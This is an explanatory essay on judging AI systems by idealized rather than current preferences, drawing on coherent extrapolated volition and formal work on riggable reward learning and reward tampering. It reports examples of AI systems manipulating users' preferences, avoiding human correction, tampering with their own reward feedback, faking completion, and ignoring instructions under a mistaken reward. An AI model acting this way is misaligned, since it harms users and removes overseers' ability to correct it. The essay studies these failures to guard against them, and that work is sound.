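# Judging AI by Idealized Rather Than Current Preferences as a Defence Against Manipulation

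## How an AI can shape the preferences it is judged by, and what idealization is meant to change

AI alignment is the attempt to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. It needs a reference standard, the preferences or values against which people judge a system's goals or conduct. The obvious choice is people's current preferences, meaning whatever they want or endorse when they judge the system. Another is their idealized preferences, meaning what they would want after some specified improvement, such as fuller information, more time to think or greater consistency. Moral philosophers have long used this idea, mainly to explain what is good for a person or what a person has reason to do. Its best-known form in AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's idealized wishes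 rather than its present ones.

An AI system that talks with people, or chooses what they watch, can change what they want. If they then judge it by their new preferences, the system can earn a better judgment by changing those preferences. One reason to use idealized preferences instead is that they seem harder to manipulate, since showing someone a video does not obviously change what that person would have thought after careful reflection. How much protection this gives depends on details that the phrase "on reflection" often leaves out, and a small worked example shows most of them.

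### A recommender that converts its user

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommender system with one user, Bob. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Bob starts out hating conspiracy theories, and his original self scores each conspiracy recommendation at −100 and each step in which the system does nothing at +10. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and this influenced Bob scores each further recommendation at +100 and each step in which the system does nothing at −100. If the system stops recommending conspiracy theories, Bob goes back to his original self.

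In the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, the function that assigns rewards stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it vary with the person's state of mind, and let the system's actions change that state. Someone then has to decide which state of mind does the scoring. Over three steps the choice matters a good deal:

| Conduct over three steps | Each step scored by Bob as he then is | All steps scored by the original Bob | All steps scored by the influenced Bob |
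|---|---|---|---|
| Always show conspiracies | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | −300 | +300 |
| Always do nothing | 10 + 10 + 10 = +30 | +30 | −300 |

The first scoring column is roughly how a recommender works when it learns from clicks, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. Scored this way over *H* steps, converting Bob earns −100 + 100(*H* − 1), while leaving him alone earns 10*H*. Leaving him alone is better over two steps, by 20 to 0, but conversion scores higher over three or more, and its lead grows by 90 with each additional step. A stronger objection from the original Bob would only delay this result. If he scored the first recommendation at −10,000, conversion would still come out ahead after 113 steps. The system doesn't need malice to manipulate Bob, because his mind is part of the environment it acts on and changing it raises the system's score.

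One could accept that, if the scores are right, Bob really is better off converted. Carroll and colleagues answer that the total depends on two contested assumptions: that a person's scores can be added up over time, and that his different selves score on the same scale. They also consider letting the original Bob scale his objection with the number of steps, so that the total never favours conversion. But the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and the two could go on outscoring each other indefinitely. The +100 therefore cannot settle whether conversion is good or bad for Bob, because the scores that make the total positive come from a self that the system created.

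Self-ratification here means that pattern, in which an AI is judged acceptable because its own influence changed the preferences it is judged by. The influence must be the reason for the approval. If a system changes Bob's taste in music, but Bob would approve of its conduct both before and after the change, it has influenced him without ratifying itself.

Self-ratifying influence is not always harmful. Carroll and colleagues describe a second user, Diana, who lies tired on the couch scrolling through her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores the nudge at −100 and energized Diana scores it at +100, so her case is mathematically identical to Bob's. Yet many people who object to the conspiracy feed will be inclined to side with the trainer. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of the scores may not be enough to identify the right answer. The trainer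 may well be helping Diana, but her later enthusiasm is poor evidence of that, since the nudge would make her enthusiastic whether or not it helped her.

Other writers have described the same problem. Kanwal and Tran (2026) observe in *Constructive Alignment* that testing whether preferences are satisfied cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system's own objectives become the user's preferences after long interaction. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), many alignment methods invite this kind of problem by treating one set of values or preferences as a static target.

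A simple way to protect Bob is to score everything by his original preferences. The conspiracy feed then gets −300, and the system leaves him alone. But the same rule can cause lock-in, which means holding a person to earlier preferences after a legitimate change of mind. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the scoring began, the system would keep him one, and pull him back if he ever came to his senses. Lock-in is a large part of the reason for wanting a better standard than a person's preferences at a single moment.

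### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces idealized preferences with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. There is a plain sense in which Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition.

Yudkowsky gives four ways to describe what is wrong with handing Fred box A, as he asked. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will later wish he had chosen box B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and named box A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B.

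In Fred's case all four lead to the same box, so it hardly matters which one a helper uses. They come apart as soon as the helper is able to work on Fred. A helper whose only aim is that Fred be pleased when he opens the box, and stay pleased when he looks back, could hand over box A and train him to love empty boxes. That is the conspiracy feed again, and it satisfies the first two descriptions. It fails the last two, which concern Fred as he was when he asked. That Fred, given the fact he lacked, would have chosen box B, and no amount of later work on him changes this. (Yudkowsky also mentions that one might quietly move the diamond into box A. That is influence too, but it changes the world to suit Fred's wish and leaves the wish alone.)

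An idealized preference is therefore a fact about what a person would want under certain conditions. The real Fred may never explicitly want box B, and may die still believing in box A. An idealized preference also differs from a forecast of what people will come to think. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's proposal, rejects asking an AI to predict what civilization will believe in a thousand years, partly because the AI itself would affect the outcome. The companion article on LessWrong, which treats the idea as a theory of what "right" means, makes a similar point with the example of a pill that makes you want to kill people. On this theory, the pill would make you want to do something other than what is right, without making killing right for you.

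### What an idealized standard is made of

Fred is an easy case because he lacks one fact and would be glad to learn it. A standard for judging AI systems has to cover much harder cases, so its designer has to specify four things.

Idealization starts from a person at a particular time and in a particular state, whose attitudes are to be improved. According to Yudkowsky, this starting point matters however good the improvement is. To ask what Bob would think if he were wiser, one needs some idea of what counts as wiser, and if that idea is to be Bob's, it has to come from Bob as he is. The extrapolation, as Yudkowsky puts it, must climb "from the foothills of your current self". The result therefore depends on which self counts as current. Kanwal and Tran, for example, include a test of "reflective endorsement" that asks whether a person, judging from the preferences held at the end of the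 interaction, still supports how things went. Taken alone, that test would pass the conspiracy feed, because Bob is a believer by the end, and reflection gives no protection if it starts from the person the AI has made. Kanwal and Tran pair the test with limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs.

The idealization procedure is the rule that turns actual attitudes into idealized ones. It usually involves information, time to think, consistency, and changes in the person that the person would endorse. Information settled Fred's case completely, but consistency often settles much less. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One of those preferences has to change, but consistency doesn't determine which. A helper might offer all three toppings at once and see what the person takes, or explain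 the circle and ask again, though the new answer might depend on how the helper explains it.

A procedure also has to exclude some experiences that would change Bob's mind, such as the conspiracy feed. Otherwise, it would count the manipulation as part of his reflection. LessWrong therefore distinguishes valid arguments from arguments that merely change our minds. An extreme example of the latter is a spinning pattern of pixels that hacks the viewer's brain. The distinction is supposed to depend on conditions that the person would endorse, which is easy to apply to spinning pixels but much harder to apply to a slanted documentary or a very charming chatbot.

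A standard that covers more than one person needs a rule for combining their preferences, which includes deciding who is in the group. Arbital proposes including everyone now alive, and explains why it leaves out animals and the dead. Yudkowsky does not assume the resulting verdict will be neat, and suggests three rough measures of its quality. Spread is how far the result is unpredictable or random. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want a banana if he got one but would complain indignantly if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the verdict to the person as he is now, ranging from short distance, where he would readily agree once he heard the explanation, to long distance, where he would find the verdict incomprehensible. Distance is probably the most important measure for judging an AI, because a person can check a short-distance verdict himself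 but has to trust whoever worked out a long-distance one.

### From informed desires to reflective equilibrium

The oldest and simplest idealizations change little except what a person knows. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two cases that motivate them. A woman wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail, so getting what she wants would not benefit her. Someone else has no desire for pineapple, having never tasted it, but would love it and so would benefit from it. On what Sobel calls the full information account, what is good for a person is determined by the preferences she would have if she accurately understood her options, including what it would be like to live with each, but were otherwise as she is. Philosophers including Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and John Rawls have defended or developed such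 accounts.

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone should improve desires if desires are what make things good for people. People change a watch's weak battery because there is a correct time that the watch might otherwise miss. They would have no such reason if the time were whatever the watch showed. By the same reasoning, either informed desires track an independent right answer, in which case desires are not what make things good, or there is no reason to improve them. Sobel replies that the reason to inform desires is to show people what they are choosing between. Someone who runs an ice-cream tasting may have the tasters cleanse their palates between flavours so that they get a truer impression of each one, and the organizer needs no view about which flavour ought to win.

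That reply supports changes that give Bob a more accurate picture of his options, but not changes that simply make him easier to please. This limit makes the reply useful well beyond the dispute that prompted it.

Railton's version relies on what the informed self would want the actual self to want, which makes the informed self an adviser. This makes a difference in Fred's case. A fully informed Fred has no wish to look inside the boxes, because he already knows what is in them, but he would certainly want the actual Fred to look. Michael Smith defended a comparable theory of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994).

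Ideal observer theories go further by not basing the judge on any particular person. The ideal observer Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 is omniscient, and Brandt describes such a judge as also impartial and calm. Converting Bob could not sway this judge, because the judge is not an improved version of Bob. For the same reason, the verdict no longer has much claim to be Bob's own.

In reflective equilibrium, a method associated with Rawls, a person compares her judgements about particular cases with the general principles she accepts, and revises one or the other until they fit. The real person can do the revising over time, so the method doesn't need an imagined expert. This is attractive, and it also means that an AI can take part. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models could support a computational version of the method, but also warns of an "alignment-induced consensus".

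### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm recommended ideal preference theories as a promising approach to machine ethics. Yudkowsky had already put forward the most ambitious of these, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by acting on CEV. He originally defined it in one dense sentence, which he calls poetic and then explains. The first four clauses of that sentence describe the extrapolation procedure.

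The example of Fred and the boxes illustrates "knew more". "Thought faster" covers thinking both longer and better. For example, someone might plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought would see, and prefer, a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

The clause "were more the people we wished we were" goes further. Yudkowsky illustrates it with another version of Fred, who has decided to kill a man named Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. Examining Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that the explanation is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he had less hatred, the plan would horrify him, so his volition does not include it. Few readers will disagree with that conclusion, but the clause lets whoever runs the procedure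 change Fred's character as well as his information, based on their judgment of which of his wishes are deeper. That leaves much more room for error and abuse than telling him which box has the diamond.

Yudkowsky includes the phrase "had grown up farther together" because people form their views in the company of others, so the procedure should not model the person each of us would become alone. He adds that some social influences may not be worth modelling and gives the example of trash television, which is similar to Bob's conspiracy feed.

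The next two clauses deal with uncertainty and disagreement. CEV applies "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", so the AI should keep options open and wait when humanity's course depends on decisions that people have yet to make. It also applies where wishes "cohere rather than interfere". This depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. In Arbital's example, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that on reflection, but it should leave pizza toppings alone, because people may never agree about them.

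The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" gives Fred a say in which of his desires count, before anyone works out what they imply. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" lets the procedure revise or replace itself. Yudkowsky saw CEV as a first step, meant mainly to find out what arrangement humanity would choose to replace it with. He hoped this would spare the programmers from having to get everything right the first time.

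Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has no fixed moral content independent of what idealized people would want, and *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects to this. If idealized humanity endorsed a benevolent deception, an AI that followed CEV would deceive people. The paper instead proposes a minimum standard of honesty and lawfulness that no extrapolated wish can override. The objection is hard to answer within CEV, because a programmer who guarantees a particular result is no longer asking what people would want.

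### The proposal and two worries about it

The proposal borrows from these theories for a narrower purpose than Yudkowsky's. It would judge an AI by idealized preferences so that the AI cannot earn approval by changing people. In Bob's case, evaluators would start from the original Bob, choose an idealization procedure, and ask what he would think of the conspiracy feed if he had accurate information and time to consider it. If he would still score each recommendation at −100, the feed gets −300 over three steps, and nothing the system does to the actual Bob during those steps can raise that score.

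That result depends largely on the fixed starting point, which the simple remedy of letting the original Bob do the scoring also has. Idealization also lets the standard differ from the original Bob's preferences where he is mistaken. If he had begun as a believer, better information might have changed his mind, and the standard would then favour his leaving. Idealization is meant to resist manipulation without locking in his original preferences, which a snapshot of those preferences cannot do.

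Carroll and colleagues group CEV with standards that treat a single reward function as the correct one. They see nothing wrong with such a standard if its designer has chosen the right function, but they say that choosing it is very hard in complex settings. They add that nobody can put a real person into the ideal state and ask for an opinion, so even if the standard is well chosen, someone still has to find out what it implies. Both difficulties give an AI opportunities for manipulation.

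The AI might shape the idealization itself, either by influencing Bob before anyone fixes the starting point or by taking part in the reflection. The second route is plausible. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) already uses language models to lead people through reflective conversations that draw out their preferences. The rationale is sensible: people in unfamiliar situations do not have ready-made preferences and form them by reflecting. But if a preference forms during the conversation, whatever chooses the questions helps form it, so a system whose own conduct is being judged should probably not choose them.

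The other worry is that idealization may not settle on a single verdict, and that an AI may exploit this latitude without influencing anyone. Yudkowsky asks Fred, now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, a second question, about what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible Freds, all properly educated, would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky also accepts that different satisfactory definitions of volition might lead to different stable endpoints, each best by its own criterion, but this does not much worry him as long as the endpoint is a nice place to live. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) counts this indeterminacy among the main problems for the view that a person's idealized self determines what that person should value, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) does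 not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint.

The latitude of the standard is the range of verdicts that equally acceptable procedures can reach. It does little harm when the person choosing the procedure has no stake in the result. But the recommender might be the one choosing how Bob's improved self becomes informed. It could have him read the conspiracy theories alongside their best critics, or hear the most able believers at length before he meets any critic. Both procedures count as "more information", and both give him plenty of time. If only the second would leave him a believer, the recommender can choose it and meet the standard without having shown the real Bob any videos.

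## The condition that makes self-ratification impossible

The proposal for judging the conspiracy feed protects against self-ratification by starting with Bob as he was before the system reached him, since idealization alone does not protect against it.

If evaluators wait until the three steps are over before idealizing Bob's preferences, they start from a conspiracy theorist who may treat accurate information as part of the cover-up, so the feed can still earn +300 for converting him. The original Bob's preferences give it −300 even without idealization. The table below separates idealization from independence.

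| | Preferences as they are | Idealized preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI can influence the standard** | Each step scored by Bob as he then is, as in a feed driven by clicks | What Bob would think after accurate information and reflection, starting from whoever he is when the evaluation begins |
| **The AI cannot influence the standard** | Every step scored by the original Bob | What the original Bob would have thought after accurate information and reflection, under a procedure settled before the system started |

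Idealization could protect Bob by itself only if reflection reliably undid the conversion. The believer and the original Bob would then reach the same verdict, and the system would gain nothing by converting him. Even then, independence is what protects him, because the verdict no longer depends on whether the system has converted him. Whether reflection has this effect on real conspiracy theorists is an empirical question, and a designer would be unwise to assume that it does.

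Idealization adds a way to avoid lock-in. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user wants at the outset and then keeps encouraging his unhealthy patterns of thought, even if he was bound to question them later.

An independent standard can still allow an AI to change people. The trainer who nudges Diana off the couch when she is tired may meet the standard if Diana, as she was that morning, would have approved of the nudge on reflection.

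### Three envelopes

The worry that a learning system might tamper with what it learns is older than this proposal. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) points out that a system still learning its values already has some, and that acting on them can give it a motive to manipulate how its later values are selected. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when such a motive exists and illustrates the answer with an example involving an envelope.

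Someone switches on an AI and tells it to maximize the reward that was written in an envelope an hour ago. The AI can try to find out what was written, but it cannot change it. If the AI is told instead to maximize whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write down a reward that is easy to get and put it in the envelope itself. In a third version, the AI must maximize the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI can still write its own message, but it would learn nothing from that message about what would otherwise have been there.

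None of these examples involves idealization. The writer may be ignorant, tired or drunk, and the instructions still differ completely in whether the AI can gain by interfering. The envelope that would have existed without the AI also shows that an independent standard doesn't have to be fixed in the past. It can follow a person's later development, as long as the AI plays no part in that development. This version matters most for idealized preferences, because usually nobody has done the reflection, so the standard has to refer to what would happen if somebody did.

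### Learning a standard and choosing one

The formal account concerns an AI that has to learn its reward function while it is already trying to earn reward. The AI takes actions and receives observations, and the sequence of both is a history, *h*. A reward function *R* assigns a score to every complete history. A learning process, *ρ*, is a rule that gives the probability that each reward function is the right one, once a history is complete:

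*P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*)

This definition is very permissive. It covers both a system that investigates what its users want and a system that sets its own reward by pressing a lever, since the lever press is part of the history.

To separate these, Armstrong and colleagues bring in the possible worlds the AI might be in. A world, *μ*, specifies how likely each observation is after any history and any action, so it includes what people would say in answer to questions that nobody ends up asking. The AI has prior beliefs, *ξ*, about which world it is in. A learning process is uninfluenceable if there is some fixed rule, *η*, that links worlds to reward functions and satisfies, for every reward function and every complete history,

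*P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *μ*, *η*) × *P*(*μ* | *h*, *ξ*), summed over all worlds *μ*.

The AI's actions enter the right-hand side only through *P*(*μ* | *h*, *ξ*), its beliefs about which world it is in. The AI can learn more about the world by acting, but *η* already determines which reward function is right in each world. This makes self-ratification by changing the standard impossible almost by definition. The hard part is finding an *η* that anyone would want to use.

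There is a weaker condition, which concerns averages. Let *e*(*h*) be the average of the candidate reward functions, each weighted by its probability after the history *h*. Suppose the AI has reached some partial history *g* and is choosing a policy *π*, meaning a plan for what to do next. The process is unriggable if

Σ *P*(*h* | *g*, *π*, *ξ*) × *e*(*h*), summed over all complete histories *h*,

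comes out the same for every policy. Otherwise it is riggable, and the AI can push the expected result towards a reward function that it finds easier to satisfy.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and the proof takes only a few steps. The expected probability of a reward function *R*, under policy *π*, is

Σ *P*(*h* | *g*, *π*, *ξ*) × *P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*), summed over *h*.

If the process is uninfluenceable, one can replace *P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) with the sum over worlds given above. Changing the order of the two sums leaves, for each world, the factor *P*(*R* | *μ*, *η*) multiplied by the average probability that the AI will assign to that world once its history is complete. That average must equal the probability it assigns now, *P*(*μ* | *g*, *ξ*), because nobody can expect in advance that honest evidence will move their beliefs in a particular direction. A doctor can't raise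 a patient's expected chance of having a disease by choosing which test to run. So the whole expression reduces to

Σ *P*(*R* | *μ*, *η*) × *P*(*μ* | *g*, *ξ*), summed over *μ*,

which no longer contains the policy. If the probabilities do not depend on the policy, the average reward function doesn't either.

### A child asks a parent about a career

Armstrong and colleagues apply these definitions to a child who cannot decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child will ask one parent and treat the answer as final. A banker's career scores 10 on the banker's reward function, while a doctor's career scores only 1 on the doctor's, so the child does better if the answer is "banker". In what follows, the rule for learning from the answer stays the same, and only the child's beliefs about the parents change.

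| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

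When the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. But if the child knows that they disagree, and how, then choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a career, which Armstrong and colleagues say is not really learning.

The case with four equally likely combinations fails the stricter test, even though neither parent is a better bet than the other. Consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banking is right while this world is still possible, so banking has to be right in this world. By the same reasoning, a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain that medicine is right, so medicine has to be right in this world too. No fixed rule can satisfy both requirements. The answer in this world depends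 on whom the child asks, but this doesn't show up in the average because the opposite disagreement is equally likely.

That balance is fragile. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives an example in which the child, here a robot, finds the father's diary and learns that he would answer "doctor". Asking him now has no chance of producing "banker", while asking the mother still has a one-half chance, so the process has become riggable because the robot learned something true. The essay compares this with a case in which a ghost will possess whichever parent the robot asks and give the ghost's own opinion. Before any diary is found, the robot would see the same answers with the same probabilities in both cases. But finding the ghost's diary would change what the robot expects from both parents equally, because the ghost determines both answers.

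Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, which the ghost illustrates. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour. This offers limited reassurance, because the construction may require inventing facts, such as the ghost's opinion, that correspond to nothing people care about.

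### Losing at chess on purpose

An AI can badly distort an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an AI that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides its side. On heads it plays white and is rewarded if white wins, and on tails it plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the AI may swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Either way, it has a one-half chance of being assigned the reward for a white victory, so the process is unriggable.

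The AI should still make the swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one. If it then plays white, it earns its reward when black wins. The swap leaves the average reward function unchanged, but the AI now does the opposite of what the designer intended in every game.

Checking averages can miss manipulation. A recommender could move half of its users away from a taste that is hard to satisfy in their case, and move the other half towards it. An audit that compared the overall distribution of preferences before and after would show no change. An audit has to check whether the standard for each person depends on what the system did.

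An AI using a riggable process may also choose an action that is certain to be worse by every standard it is considering. Suppose the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" is charged a fee of 1 for asking the mother. By the banker's reward function, asking her yields 9 and asking the father yields 10. By the doctor's, asking her yields 0 and asking the father yields 1, so asking the father is better under both. The child asks the mother anyway, because her answer selects the banker's reward function, which gives 9, while the father's would select the doctor's, which gives only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an AI maximizing an unriggable process never makes this kind of choice, while any riggable process will produce it under some relabelling of its reward functions.

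### What the trained agents did

To test these ideas, Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a four-by-three grid. Money lies one step north of the agent's starting square and is worth 10 to a banker. A stethoscope lies one step south and is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east, and each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each career a probability of one half.

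The experiment compared two kinds of agent over 1,000 runs of each set-up. Both were trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move by trial and error. The ordinary agent follows whichever parent it asks first. The counterfactual agent follows the answer it would have received under a fixed default policy of walking east to the mother, whether or not it goes there. The experiment treats the mother's answer as correct.

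| What the agent believes about the parents | Ordinary agent, by its own reckoning | Ordinary agent, by the correct standard | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The most telling result comes when both parents would say "doctor". The ordinary agent can predict this, but its reward function changes only if it asks. As long as it avoids both parents, it keeps its even split between the two careers, so it goes straight for the money, which it values at 4.9 (half of the banker's 10, minus 0.1 for one move). By the doctor's standard, which both parents would have confirmed, it achieves nothing and scores −0.1. The counterfactual agent already knows what the mother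 would say, so it fetches the stethoscope and scores 0.9. By not asking, the ordinary agent gets judged by a standard it likes without deceiving or persuading anyone.

When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary agent reaches the right square, but first walks to the mother and back to get an answer it could already predict. That detour explains the difference between 9.5 and 9.9.

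The 2.45 score should be interpreted more cautiously. With all four combinations equally likely, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is closer, and does worse whenever the mother would have disagreed. But this counts as a mistake only because the mother is the authority in this experiment. If the default policy had led to the father, the same behaviour would have scored 5.2 by the correct standard. The counterfactual method protects whichever standard its designer picks, but doesn't help the designer pick one. The result for the agent that avoids asking doesn't depend on this choice, since both parents would have given the same answer.

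This world is small enough that one could work out all of these policies by hand. The experiment shows that an ordinary learning algorithm finds them without anyone programming it to be evasive.

### Tampering with feedback

People rarely get a reward function right the first time, so they keep correcting it, which gives a system more to interfere with than a single question to a parent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls it feedback tampering when an agent influences how people train or update its reward function. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to send itself an update that always gives the maximum reward.

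The main illustration is another small grid. The agent is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If it walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the reward for rocks or for diamonds by standing on certain squares. An ordinary reinforcement learner makes both rewards positive and collects everything. An agent that evaluates its plans by its present reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks.

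Everitt and colleagues then consider two uninfluenceable designs. A direct learner treats the user's intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. If the learner knows the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as it can and then gathers diamonds. A counterfactual agent, like the one that follows the mother's answer, predicts which reward function the user would have given it had it followed a fixed, harmless policy, and it also gathers diamonds.

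To explain the difference, Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's actions to its reward. In the ordinary design, such a path runs through the reward function. The uninfluenceable designs remove that path. Under their assumptions, the agent still has a reason to make the user's feedback more informative. This is usually welcome, since an agent should want to know what people want. But an independent standard does not make every way of learning about it acceptable, and Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might interrogate the user by force.

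### Three routes to self-approval

An AI can get itself approved by changing the standard, by changing the evidence about the standard or about how well the AI has met it, or by choosing how to interpret the standard. Only changing the standard is self-ratification in the strict sense, and a standard the AI cannot influence rules out only that.

An example in *Rigging is a form of wireheading* shows how easily the standard and the evidence blur together ("wireheading" usually means a system seizing control of its own reward). A bot guards the secret parts of an online forum and earns a reward for admitting users who have the right to enter, which it checks by asking for a password. Armstrong and colleagues note that the bot has a motive to give users the password while nominally asking them for it. If having the right to enter simply means knowing the password, giving it out changes who has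 the right. If the forum's owner had already drawn up a list of members, and the password was only a way of checking it, giving it out leaves the right unchanged but makes the check useless. Drawing up the list in advance therefore prevents the bot from changing who has the right, but not from ruining the check.

An AI that sincerely pursued the list would not want to ruin the check, for the same reason that forging a message in the envelope is pointless. But people cannot observe what Bob would think after ideal reflection, so in practice they estimate it and reward or approve a system according to their estimate. A system trained this way is pursuing the estimate. However securely somebody has defined the ideal Bob, the system can influence the evaluators' opinion of him, and the formal guarantee doesn't cover that opinion. Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar problem in which an agent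 leaves its reward function intact but feeds it false inputs. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

Even an assistant with no wish to cheat may restrict what people see. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that shares the human's reward function exactly but has to learn part of it, which is fixed and known only to the human. They prove that the best assistant must sometimes leave the human less well informed, even when another action would have the same effects and leave her observations intact. The assistant may do this to convey something that only it knows. If she chooses by immediate results, it may hide information so that her choice reveals her preferences, though this reason disappears if she can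 simply tell it what she prefers. If she makes more mistakes when she has all the facts, it may withhold some to make her decision easier.

Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception. A human who knows the assistant's policy can account for it, so she becomes less certain but not systematically wrong. They also prove that there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. But someone using a commercial recommender is unlikely to know its policy, so her beliefs about how well it serves her could become systematically wrong.

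Choosing an interpretation requires no tampering. *Reward function learning*, an essay on the same formalism, warns that an uninfluenceable standard can still be a bad one. Suppose a robot has to learn what to do in a household with an adult and an infant. The rule "find out what the adult wants and do it" is uninfluenceable, but so is "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite". Asking the infant, who answers at random, is also uninfluenceable, as is a reward function that never learns anything.

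A defender of the formal approach might object that if an AI can switch between such rules, its actions affect the result, so the process is riggable. On this view, choosing an interpretation is a way of changing the standard. This is correct if the designer has written down a complete *η*. But "what Bob would want on reflection" has the latitude described earlier, so it fits many versions of *η*, each of which may be independent of the AI. If the AI, or a developer who wants it to pass, picks the version, the result will still satisfy the definition of uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this gap. They note that even "asking a parent" needs definitions of "asking" and "parent", and that supplying these could require solving the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols come to refer to things in the world.

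Kanwal and Tran raise a more basic difficulty. An uninfluenceable process learns facts that exist independently of the AI, and they doubt that preferences are such facts. Citing decades of research in psychology and economics, they argue that people often construct a preference when asked for it. In a well-known experiment, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate, though the two rates carry the same information. People's stated preferences also change depending on whether they are asked to choose, rate or price the options. On this view, asking Bob what he wants is already an intervention, and he may have had no preference for the AI to discover before it asked.

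An independent standard may still be possible. Even if Bob has no settled preference between two treatments, there may well be a fact about what he would say if somebody gave him both rates and a week to think. That fact can be part of a world *μ*, and the AI need not have any power over it. But somebody had to choose the two rates and the week, and a different choice might have led Bob to a different answer. The research that Kanwal and Tran collect is therefore weak evidence against independence and much stronger evidence that the choice of procedure will often determine the verdict.

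### Independence and later correction

Designers who want to keep a standard out of an AI's reach have to fix its meaning in advance, and they may get it wrong. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if humans can modify a learning process at run time, it "will almost certainly be riggable". If the AI can affect the people who modify the process, the expected result depends on what the AI does. The would-have-been envelope avoids this only by ruling out some later corrections. If its author notices an hour later that the instruction was a disaster, and the AI caused the disaster, a correction written in response doesn't count, because the envelope would not have contained it without the AI.

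*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm a mistake in a fixed standard can do. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI tries to satisfy a human reward function that it has to infer, much like the direct learner on the diamond grid. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the human knows the risky action's value. In one case out of ten, the programmers have made a sign error, and the AI believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, because both values are higher than 1. The human therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No game can gain more than 2, so no strategy gives the human a positive expected result.

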